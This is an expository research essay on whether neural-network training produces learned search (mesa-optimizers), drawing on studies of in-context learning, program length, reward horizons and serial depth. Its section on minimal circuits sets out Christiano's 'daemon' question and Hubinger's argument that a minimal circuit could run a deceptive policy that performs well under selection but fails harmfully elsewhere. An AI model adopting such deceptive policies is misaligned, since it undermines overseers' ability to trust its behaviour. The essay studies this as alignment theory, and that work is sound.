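A one-dimensional example shows how memorizing does better on familiar tasks and ridge regression on new ones. Suppose the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3. If the examples are (1, 2.5) and (2, 5), which lie on a line of slope 2.5, the memorizing method gives 3.0, the nearest slope in the pool, while ridge regression gives 12.5/5.25, or about 2.4. If the true slope is 3 and the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), memorizing gives 3.0 and ridge only about 2.9.

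With up to about 64 tasks, the trained transformer matched the memorizing method. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. To find the threshold, the researchers gave the network more examples per task without adding tasks. The extra data moved it toward memorizing with up to about 16,000 tasks, but toward ridge regression from about 33,000 tasks on, even though memorizing would have achieved a lower training loss. For a smaller transformer, the switch came between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.

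The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 dimensions to about 66,000 at 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered it but also hurt performance somewhat. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised it, presumably because a larger network has more room to store tasks. So the number of tasks that favors a general method depends on the network and the training setup. The moderate growth with dimension also suggests that training doesn't need to cover the space of possible tasks, whose volume grows exponentially with dimension.

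Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained such switches as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained transformers on regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn from a series of draws. In all three, the networks mostly behaved like either a memorizing or a general predictor. With t for the amount of training and D for the number of tasks, their formula for the log odds of memorizing is

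$$\eta(t,D)=\gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta-K_G(D)^\beta\big)$$

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the sizes of the two predictors as programs, estimated by compressing their code and data. The memorizing program must contain every task, so K_M grows with D. Early in training, the second term dominates and the network generalizes. As training continues, the first term grows and the network may switch to memorizing. With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly, including in conditions not used for the fit.

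Raventós and colleagues had reported that, above the threshold number of tasks, further training only brings the network closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw a slow drift toward memorizing in the urn task, even at high diversity. The time before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks, and wider networks memorized more.

A later study suggests that each description holds over a different range of task variety. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from varying numbers of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Below about 94 chains, the networks memorized. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they first learned a general method and, given enough training, later switched to memorizing. Above that, they kept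 the general method indefinitely. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because the switch takes ever longer as the number of chains approaches it, and a second estimate gave about 5,000.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between learning a general method and memorizing the chains. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing slows down as chains are added. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general circuit, and rose tenfold when they gave the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorizing. Variety made a general method more likely, but the outcome depended on which circuit formed first as well as on which would end up better. They trace the upper threshold mainly to the later layers' limited ability to recover the right stored chain from a summary of the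 sequence.

Newer work finds the same trend but no sharp boundary. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) held the number of training prompts at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192. The gap between performance on training tasks and on unseen tasks narrowed in both kinds of model, one with fixed internal features and one that learned its own.

### General methods without search

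None of these studies found a network that searches. A network could compute the ridge regression answer directly from a formula or approach it by repeated improvement. Raventós and colleagues examined only behavior, and whether such in-context learning amounts to optimization is a separate question. Gibson and colleagues traced the general circuit, which works by counting and does not generate or compare candidates. One attention layer records which symbol came before each position, and the next finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. If the current symbol is B, and three earlier B's were followed twice by A and once by C, the network predicts A with probability two-thirds.

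In its ideal form, the memorizing method is closer to a search, because it scores a list of stored tasks against the evidence. The circuit in the traced networks instead averaged information over the whole sequence into one summary that indicated the likely chain, and later layers decoded it. Moving from few tasks to many therefore replaced one fixed procedure with another.

The results also expose an ambiguity in the toy model. Its x stands for any narrowing of the options during a run, and the argument that varied environments favor a larger x does not depend on how the narrowing happens. A network can narrow the options as much by counting symbols or solving a regression formula as by searching, and probably with less computation. Variety can push training toward networks that use their input to work out what to do, but we need a further reason to expect them to do this by comparing alternatives,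 such as a task with no short formula for the answer. Puzzles like Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can be irreversible, come much closer to that condition than regression does.

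## Does pressure for short programs favor search?

Training may favor a network that searches even when it involves only one problem. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training generally leans toward less complex algorithms, where complexity can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down. They also argued that a search procedure is a highly compressed version of the policy it follows, because it has to encode only how to find good actions, not the actions themselves.

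### A list of turns or a route-finder

Their example is a network that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. Suppose, for illustration, that the path passes 3,000 forks, with two ways to turn at each. Unless the correct turns follow a pattern, storing them takes about 3,000 bits. If a program that finds a path through any maze takes only 2,000 bits, training that selected strictly for short programs would produce that program, even though the training used only one maze.

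The two programs are equally long at 2,000 forks, and the list is shorter for paths with fewer forks. Training on several mazes lowers this threshold, because the list grows with each maze while the route-finder stays the same length. With ten mazes, the route-finder is shorter once each path has more than 200 forks. In the model of task variety, by contrast, there was almost no reason to search with a single maze.

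The argument assumes that the network receives the maze as input. Otherwise, a program that planned the route in advance would have to store a map, which takes at least as many bits as the route because the map determines the correct turn at every fork. The task must also have some regularity to exploit, so the argument doesn't apply to a classifier trained on random labels, where there is nothing to compress.

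### What the route-finder has to contain

A search program needs rules for predicting and judging outcomes as well as a loop that tries alternatives. In a plain maze, these rules take few bits. Suppose the maze also has keys, locked doors and sliding floors, and their rules add 1,500 bits. The route-finder now takes 3,500 bits, which is more than the list for one maze but less than the 6,000 bits that the lists for two mazes take. In practical tasks, the rules and the objective could be far longer than the search procedure itself.

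This objection is weaker if the network needs the same knowledge anyway. A model that predicts the consequences of moves for some other purpose would need only a little extra machinery to compare them. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that, since people often plan, a system that predicts their behavior probably has to reason about planning and could reuse that ability to plan for itself.

Heuristics can also compress a policy. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps a hand on the left wall eventually reaches the exit. That rule is probably much shorter than 2,000 bits, and it works in every such maze without comparing routes. It also leads into many dead ends, so a task that rewarded short routes would rule it out. So whether pressure for short programs favors search depends on whether a short heuristic does well enough. Training may also miss a short exact method, as it did when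 some language models learned thousands of separate rules for subtraction.

### Adding a charge for time

Searching takes time. Suppose the route-finder first turns the wrong way at half of the 3,000 forks and spends 20 steps exploring each dead end and coming back. It takes 33,000 steps, while reading out the list takes 3,000. If training charges λ bits for each step, the total cost of a program is

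$$\text{cost}=\text{length}+\lambda\times\text{steps}$$

| Charge per step (λ) | Cost of the list | Cost of the route-finder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,030 | 2,330 |
| 1/30 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 5,300 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 35,000 |

For one maze, the list scores better once λ exceeds 1/30. For ten mazes, the lists take 30,000 bits, and the route-finder scores better until λ reaches about 0.93. If only time counted, the list would score better for any number of mazes. A measure of complexity due to the mathematician Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of the running time instead of the time itself. Under that measure, the route-finder's run, which is eleven times as long, would add only 3.5 more bits than the list's.

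### The smallest circuit

Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on time to disfavor them. They also conjectured that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they called this speculative. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. A short program can repeat one instruction a thousand times, but a circuit needs a thousand copies of the gates, so its size reflects how much computation it does.

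A year earlier, in *Open question*, Christiano (2018) had asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit for a problem can be a "daemon". By this he meant a system with its own goals that predicts well only because, for instance, good predictors survive selection. He suspected that it can't. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether to predict well. Whenever it solves the problem, the answer is yes, so replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well. The daemon was therefore not the smallest circuit.

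Christiano thought this would be hard to prove because the parts of a daemon's computation might be so entangled, in the extreme case by cryptographic obfuscation, that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it.

Christiano's argument also doesn't rule out search in general. A circuit can drop its reasoning about whether to cooperate, but a maze-solver may need to compare routes to find its answer. Wei Dai raised a related problem in the comments. The smallest circuit that does as well as humans at passing on their genes would save computation by directly pursuing useful subgoals, such as tasty food and friends, instead of reasoning back from reproduction each time. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and accepted that his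 own argument plausibly applied only to systems that perform well as a means to some further goal.

Hubinger argued that even this narrower claim fails, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019). His counterexample has four steps:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well enough on average first searches for a good policy and then runs it. The tasks might be of the form "classify this image, given these labeled examples".
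2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, which does well by the measure used for selection but fails harmfully elsewhere.
3. Someone combines the tasks into one large task, which starts by drawing one of the originals at random. Doing well on the large task is the same requirement as doing well on the set.
4. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for the large task, and on some inputs it runs the deceptive policy.

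The size limit applies to the whole circuit, and the smallest circuit that searches for policies won't necessarily find the smallest policy. A minimal circuit could therefore end up running a policy that wastes gates on deception.

The combining step is sound, and one commenter noted that it works for any property, not just deception. Most of the disagreement was about whether the smallest circuit would learn at all. Another commenter argued that people train image classifiers only because they can't write them directly, and that a minimal circuit would already contain the good policies. Hubinger replied that storing solutions takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm needs a constant amount of computation per task. He doubted, for example, that anything could find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function faster than something like gradient descent.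 The commenter conceded that a lookup table can't handle unlimited inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to combine very good heuristics.

The first step of Hubinger's argument already contradicts the conjecture in the 2019 paper, because a circuit that searches for a policy and then runs it is a mesa-optimizer. His argument shows what could go wrong if minimal circuits search, but not that they do. Nobody can settle the question by finding the smallest circuit for an interesting task and inspecting it, because, as Jacot (2025) notes in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, no known method for finding smallest circuits is significantly better than brute force.

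### What training penalizes

Gradient descent does not directly penalize a program's length in bits or its computation in gates. The closest common equivalent to such a penalty is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Recent theory suggests that pressure toward small weights can act as a penalty on either length or computation, depending on whether the network can loop.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision δ. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes some function. For long programs, he proved that the smallest weights θ that compute the same function satisfy

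$$\min\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p\;\sim\;\delta^p\,\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

The left side adds up the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power p. The logarithm appears because each nonzero weight also carries information through its position in the network. If the formula were exact for the maze, the list would need about 260 weights of the smallest size, and the route-finder about 180. The formula doesn't include running time, so pressure for small weights favors the route-finder in these networks.

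An ordinary forward pass goes through each layer once, so each repetition of a step needs its own copy of the weights. Jacot analyzed residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. He showed that minimizing a certain weighted sum of the weights nearly minimizes the size of the circuit that approximates the function. He also notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a program takes many more steps than it has bits. The route-finder is such a program, with 2,000 bits and 33,000 steps, so pressure on the weights would act more like the penalty on running time, which favors the list.

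Jacot's result is too loose to settle the case, because it guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 3,000 gates, the guarantee would allow 9 million, enough for either program. His weighted sum also differs from ordinary weight decay. A language model that writes out its reasoning does loop, because it applies the same weights to every new token. Musat cites proofs that this lets a transformer run any program, so pressure for short programs may affect written reasoning more than a single pass.

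Networks also favor simple functions even without a penalty on complexity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes evidence that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. But this bias doesn't show whether a network finds its answers by searching, because it concerns only which answers the network gives.

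The simplest function that fits the training data may be crude. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the bias toward simple functions causes shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial cue, such as the color of the doors in the red-door mazes. The choice of activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input, can strengthen or weaken this bias.

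The success of large networks also doesn't show that they have found short programs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical theory proves a link between generalization and the simplicity of a class of models. Recent accounts rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, without a comparable proof. Musat does bound the errors of individual networks using the size of their weights, but only for his looped networks.

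Network size has mixed effects on whether training favors search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a larger network can represent more algorithms, including searchers, while a smaller one must get more performance out of each parameter, which favors compressed policies. The regression experiments fit this, since larger networks needed more training tasks before they stopped memorizing.

### Getting there by small steps

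Gradient descent might not find the route-finder even if it had the lowest total loss, because a half-built searcher may not reduce the loss. This is the reachability problem again. A list of turns is easy to reach when the loss depends on the number of correct turns, because each turn the network learns lowers the loss a little.

Suppose a network has already learned the 3,000-bit list and makes no mistakes on its one training maze. Only the pressure for shortness can still change it. With the list intact and half of the route-finder built, the network needs 4,000 bits, more than either complete program. To switch to the route-finder, its description would have to get longer before it got shorter, which gradient descent generally avoids.

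Networks sometimes make a comparable transition. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize, and weight decay alone can cause this. On small synthetic tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, weight decay has led networks to simple and powerful representations. These results are encouraging for the compression argument, but modular addition has a short formula and doesn't require search.

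Search could also develop from parts that are useful on their own. A player that relies on heuristics would benefit from predicting where a move leads and from judging whether a position is promising. Comparing two moves by those judgments would then be a small addition, and looking one move further ahead would be another. Hubinger and colleagues thought that much would depend on how well training escapes local optima, which are parameter settings that no small change improves.

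### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution had to compress far more than gradient descent does. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, or 6 billion bits at 2 bits each. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares this with the brain's wiring. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, and specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. Listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore encode rules for wiring, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors". The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list every connection.

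Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and suggest that it might favor mesa-optimizers. Ordinary deep learning has no such funnel, because gradient descent sets every weight directly. Zador's example of a tiny instruction that calls for an enormous search is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules.

But his main conclusion was that genomes encode a great deal of ready-made behavior. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Evidently quite elaborate behavior can fit in the genome, without each animal having to work it out.

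In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a small "genomic" network to generate all the weights of a much larger one. The small network received labels for two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to its weights, and restarted the large one from the weights that the small one generated. For recognizing handwritten digits, 1,973 parameters generated a network of 636,010. The large network classified 94% of new images correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start.

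Compression also changed which solutions emerged. Simulated cheetahs with ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally from the start. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted faster than uncompressed networks that were transferred directly. But in image classification, compression gave the networks a head start without making them learn faster. The study measured performance and learning speed, neither of which can show whether a network searches. Heuristics also work well for fast video games and digit recognition.

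Later experiments extend the idea to recurrent networks, which can support more search because they can compute over many steps. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), recurrent networks with generated connections used their parameters more efficiently than directly trained ones, and their advantage grew with task difficulty. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. The comparison included only 65 competent random networks, and the two groups' weights came from different distributions.

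Limiting how much information a network inherits can also shift work to runtime. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), researchers evolved simple rules by which a large network adapts its own connections. The inherited description stays short, and the network has to learn the rest from experience.

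## Do long horizons and rare rewards favor search?

Many tasks give a reward only after a long series of actions. A chess game can last forty moves, and a box-pushing puzzle may give no reward until the last box is in place. A network trained on such tasks may not need to look ahead, even though no immediate reward shows which action is good, because training may already have taught it which actions eventually lead to reward.

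### Long horizons and stored answers

The horizon of a task is the number of steps over which rewards count. Many reinforcement-learning methods use discounting instead of a fixed cutoff. They multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so people describe a discount of 0.99 as a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

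Imagine a maze of 1,000 rooms in which the agent always knows which room it is in and only the exit gives a reward. The best door to take doesn't depend on how the agent reached the room. Training can find it by working backward from the exit, because the value V of a room s follows from the values of the rooms next to it:

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

R(s, a) is the reward for taking door a, and s′ is the room behind that door. The rooms beside the exit get their values first, then their neighbors, and so on. If the farthest room is 500 steps away, this takes 500 rounds, compared with 5 for a tiny maze. Either way, the finished policy is one arrow per room, and the agent follows the arrows without comparing routes.

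In any fully observed environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, some best policy depends only on the current state, even if chance affects the outcomes. If there is a deadline, the state must include the time left. A long horizon therefore makes the policy harder to compute but doesn't require look-ahead at run time.

Storing a move for each state is less useful when there are too many states to list. With three possible actions, 50 steps allow about 7 × 10²³ different sequences, and many of them may lead to states that training never visited. The argument that variety favors search then applies. Hubinger and colleagues attributed the appeal of search in Go, chess and shogi to the games' diverse, branching nature. On that account, a long horizon matters mainly because it multiplies the situations an agent may meet, so a single corridor of 1,000 rooms needs no search despite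 its length.

The intuition that distant rewards favor search combines three separate effects. When a reward comes late, it is hard during training to tell which of many actions earned it (the credit assignment problem). The agent may also need to know what its actions lead to. Finally, it may need to compare alternatives while it acts, and only this last need calls for a mesa-optimizer.

### How far ahead training must look

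In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied why standard reinforcement learning solves some environments and fails in others. They collected 155 environments without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They used a program to list every state of each environment, which let them compute the best policy exactly.

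In 104 of the environments, a crude rule was enough to act optimally. The agent tries each action many times, playing at random afterward until the end, and chooses the action with the highest average total reward. PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The researchers generalized this rule into a measure called the effective horizon. Suppose an algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m rounds of random play. If there are A actions to choose from and T steps in an episode, it needs T²Aᴴ steps of experience in total, where

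$$H=k+\log_A m$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is roughly how far ahead the algorithm must search exhaustively before it can rely on random play to evaluate its options.

An agent might face a 50-step task with two possible actions at each step and earn one point for every correct action until its first mistake. A correct first action followed by random play earns about 2 points on average, while a wrong one earns 0, so a few attempts reveal the difference. Giving all the points at the end doesn't change these averages, so delay alone does not lengthen the effective horizon. But if the agent is rewarded only for 50 correct actions in a row, a correct first action followed by random play succeeds once in about 563 trillion attempts, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task.

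For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This implies that fewer than 200 million steps of experience are needed, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ for a task of that length. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million, as did DQN, another standard algorithm. Across the environments that PPO solved, the estimate based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The measure applies only to environments without randomness and doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

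Laidlaw and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning tends to succeed where finding the best action takes little look-ahead. Where it takes more, training often fails, and a failed run doesn't produce a planner. The amount of look-ahead here describes how hard the task is to learn, not whether the trained network itself looks ahead. In an environment without randomness, the finished policy can be a fixed list of actions.

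### What planning added to MuZero

Even when planning improves results, it may do so only during training. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites Sutton and Barto's definition of planning as any method that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. The definition covers both background planning, which improves the policy during training, and decision-time planning, which selects the next action.

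*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates these uses by removing search from different parts of the process in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and searches it with Monte Carlo tree search. The eight tasks were 9×9 Go, the puzzle Sokoban, the Atari games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero*, a simplified Pac-Man with varying mazes, and control of three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

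| Where the program used full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead to improve the policy) | 46.7% |
| To improve the policy | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search during training accounted for most of the gain. After training, search made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum for sparse rewards. Even during training, deep search was often unnecessary, and trees two steps deep gave reasonable results in Go and Sokoban. As in Hex, training had transferred much of the benefit of search into a network that could act without it.

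Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and testing them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulated continuations, then hurt as the model's errors accumulated. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than they would have after training on the new mazes. The learned judgments that guided the search, about which moves were promising and which positions were good, did not carry over well. This weakens the argument from variety, because a searcher in a new environment also needs a way to evaluate what it finds there.

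These results come mostly from single tasks with little randomness. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. MuZero's designers also built its search by hand, so the experiments measure how useful search is, not how likely training is to produce it.

### What a general agent must know

An agent may know the consequences of its actions without using that knowledge to search. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* says that deliberate pursuit of a goal requires an internal goal, a world model, and a mechanism that repeatedly runs the model to search for good actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about the world model requirement in *General agents contain world models*, whose conference version had the stronger title *General agents need world models*.

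Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and its policy is deterministic. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then pressing a button there, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

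Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues showed how to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method makes the agent choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a button opens a door on 30% of presses, and the agent must press it 100 times. With its first action, the agent commits either to at most k openings or to more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than" when k is 20 and "at most" when k is 40. As k increases, the agent switches near 30, so its policy contains the information that the probability is about 0.3.

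Each press uses two subgoals, one for the press and one for its result, and the initial commitment adds another, so a goal with 100 presses has depth 201. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05. This limit rises to about 0.15 with only 10 presses, or with 100 presses and δ = 0.9. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model, and a long enough goal can require an accurate model even when the failure rate is high.

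The second part of the theorem shows that if all the goals concern only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This result is relevant to proposals for short-sighted training as a safeguard. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

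Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. The button-pressing agent could store a list with "more than" for every k below 30 and "at most" for the rest. Anyone could work out the probability from that list, even though the agent never compares the outcomes. An amortized network with enough stored competence would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

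The theorem also depends on the agent's ability to pursue many goals. In the 1,000-room maze, a policy for reaching one exit holds one arrow per room, or at most 2,000 bits if every room has four doors. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) examines what a policy for a single goal reveals. Learning that a policy is optimal rules out every environment in which it wouldn't be, so the arrows carry some information about the maze, but not a full model of what lies behind each door.

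*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. In the proof for partly observed environments, the optimal policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because the goals have no deadline, so random movement eventually reaches every required state. The agent needs to know which branch of the goal is more likely to succeed, but it never plans a route. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. A time limit would also give the agent a reason to look for short routes.

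Earlier proofs required agents to be competent on every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) required only a low average failure rate, and showed that agents with partial information need a memory that preserves the differences that matter for prediction. Agents need to represent only what their goals test, so a long task with narrow demands may require only a narrow model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the earlier assumption that the agent is told its task. An agent that sees only its own history must hold any knowledge of the environment in its memory.

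The assumption of a fixed failure rate is strong. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, a suboptimal policy without memory or randomness exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The original theorem still holds at a given depth, but no such agent can stay within the same failure rate at every depth. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For example, an agent may know exactly how a door on its usual route works but be wrong about a door it never uses.

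### When rewards are rare

Rare rewards can prevent an agent from learning anything. In the task that rewards only 50 correct actions in a row, random play succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. If every training episode earns zero, the reward gives gradient descent no signal that favors a planner over any other policy.

Look-ahead at run time doesn't solve the problem by itself either. A planner that looks five steps ahead won't find a reward 50 steps away, and checking every sequence of 50 actions would take about 10¹⁵ trials, even with only two actions to choose from at each step. A stored policy needs one lookup per action, however far away the reward is. Unless the planner can divide the task into parts, a longer horizon increases the computation needed for search far faster than the computation needed to use a stored policy. MuZero avoids exhaustive search by estimating the value of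 positions beyond its search tree, but it has to learn those estimates from rewards too.

Designers can add small rewards for progress without changing the best policy, a technique called reward shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in 77 variants of their grid worlds. The effective horizon predicted the change in how much experience training needed only moderately well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and a rival measure predicted it better for DQN. Shaping helps training get started, but if each good step brings an immediate reward, the agent has less need to look ahead.

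An agent that starts from a partly competent policy is more likely to reach rewards, even though they are as rare as before. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in 82 environments, using policies trained on human play or on similar environments, and the effective horizon again helped predict how the amount of training experience needed would change. Easier versions of a task could have the same effect. Suppose an agent trains on a new maze in every episode, and some exits are only a few rooms away. It can earn rewards in the small mazes, and if it can see the layouts, a procedure for comparing routes would also work in larger ones. If the maze were always the same, the agent could instead learn which way to go in each room, even with the exit 500 rooms away.

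## How much search fits in one pass through a network?

A network that compares routes has to finish comparing them before it acts, and many networks get only one forward pass per move or token. A network with ten billion weights performs roughly ten billion multiplications per token, but most of them happen in parallel. It may have only a few dozen layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. The limit on search is therefore often serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

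### Wide trees and long chains

Suppose a player has b possible moves in every position and looks d moves ahead. The tree of continuations ends in bᵈ positions. With b = 3 and d = 10, that is 59,049 final positions, and the whole tree has 88,573. A program that handles one position at a time needs at least one step for each. A parallel machine can generate all the positions on one level together and score all the final ones together. It still has to pass the results back level by level, because the value of a position depends on the values of the positions that follow it. Ten rounds to generate the tree and ten to pass the results back are enough, so the parallel machine needs 20 rounds instead of 88,573 steps.

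However, the machine must hold a whole level at once. Looking 30 moves ahead this way would require scoring about 2 × 10¹⁴ final positions. Practical programs drop unpromising branches. A program that keeps only the ten best positions on each level examines about 900 positions over 30 moves. But it can't generate level 12 until it has chosen which positions to keep on level 11, so the 30 rounds have to happen in order. A network with fewer than 30 successive steps can't finish this search, no matter how much it computes in each step.

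### Doubling paths

Some problems can be solved in fewer serial steps by using more memory. In the maze of 1,000 rooms, working backward from the exit took 500 rounds. Suppose a network instead starts with a list, for each room, of the rooms within one step and their distances. In each round, it adds to every list the lists of the rooms already on it, which doubles the distance covered. After nine rounds, the lists cover 512 steps, and the agent takes the door that leads to the room nearest the exit. The 1,000 lists can hold up to 1,000 rooms each, or a million entries in total.

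The trick requires a list of every state, which is impossible in chess. It also relies on two half-routes always joining into a whole route. When actions have random results, a plan has to cover every place the agent might end up, so joining halves no longer works so simply. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) cites a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit of reasonable size can solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, the standard model of environments with chance.

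### What small transformers learned

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that a transformer can learn path doubling from examples. The network received a list of one-way connections between points, called vertices, with a start and a goal, and had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. A network can succeed by following either one to its end.

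The network's performance depended strongly on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, and a network trained on such graphs did poorly on longer lookaheads, even those that had occurred in training. The researchers built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't help. After 883 million of these examples, with graphs of up to 41 vertices, a network of only six layers was almost perfect on all the test sets.

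Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights, noted which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important weight carried. In almost all examples they found the doubling method. Each vertex's token stored the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged sets, so a set could double in size. They found no such pattern when they analyzed an untrained network the same way. The trained network often merged smaller sets than it could have, probably because it had more layers than it needed. This may explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

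This result is good evidence that training can put a search inside a forward pass, since the network picks the next vertex according to whether it leads to the goal. But the task required only search, and the researchers had removed the heuristics that usually compete with it. The network also fills in a table for all vertices at once instead of trying one plan after another.

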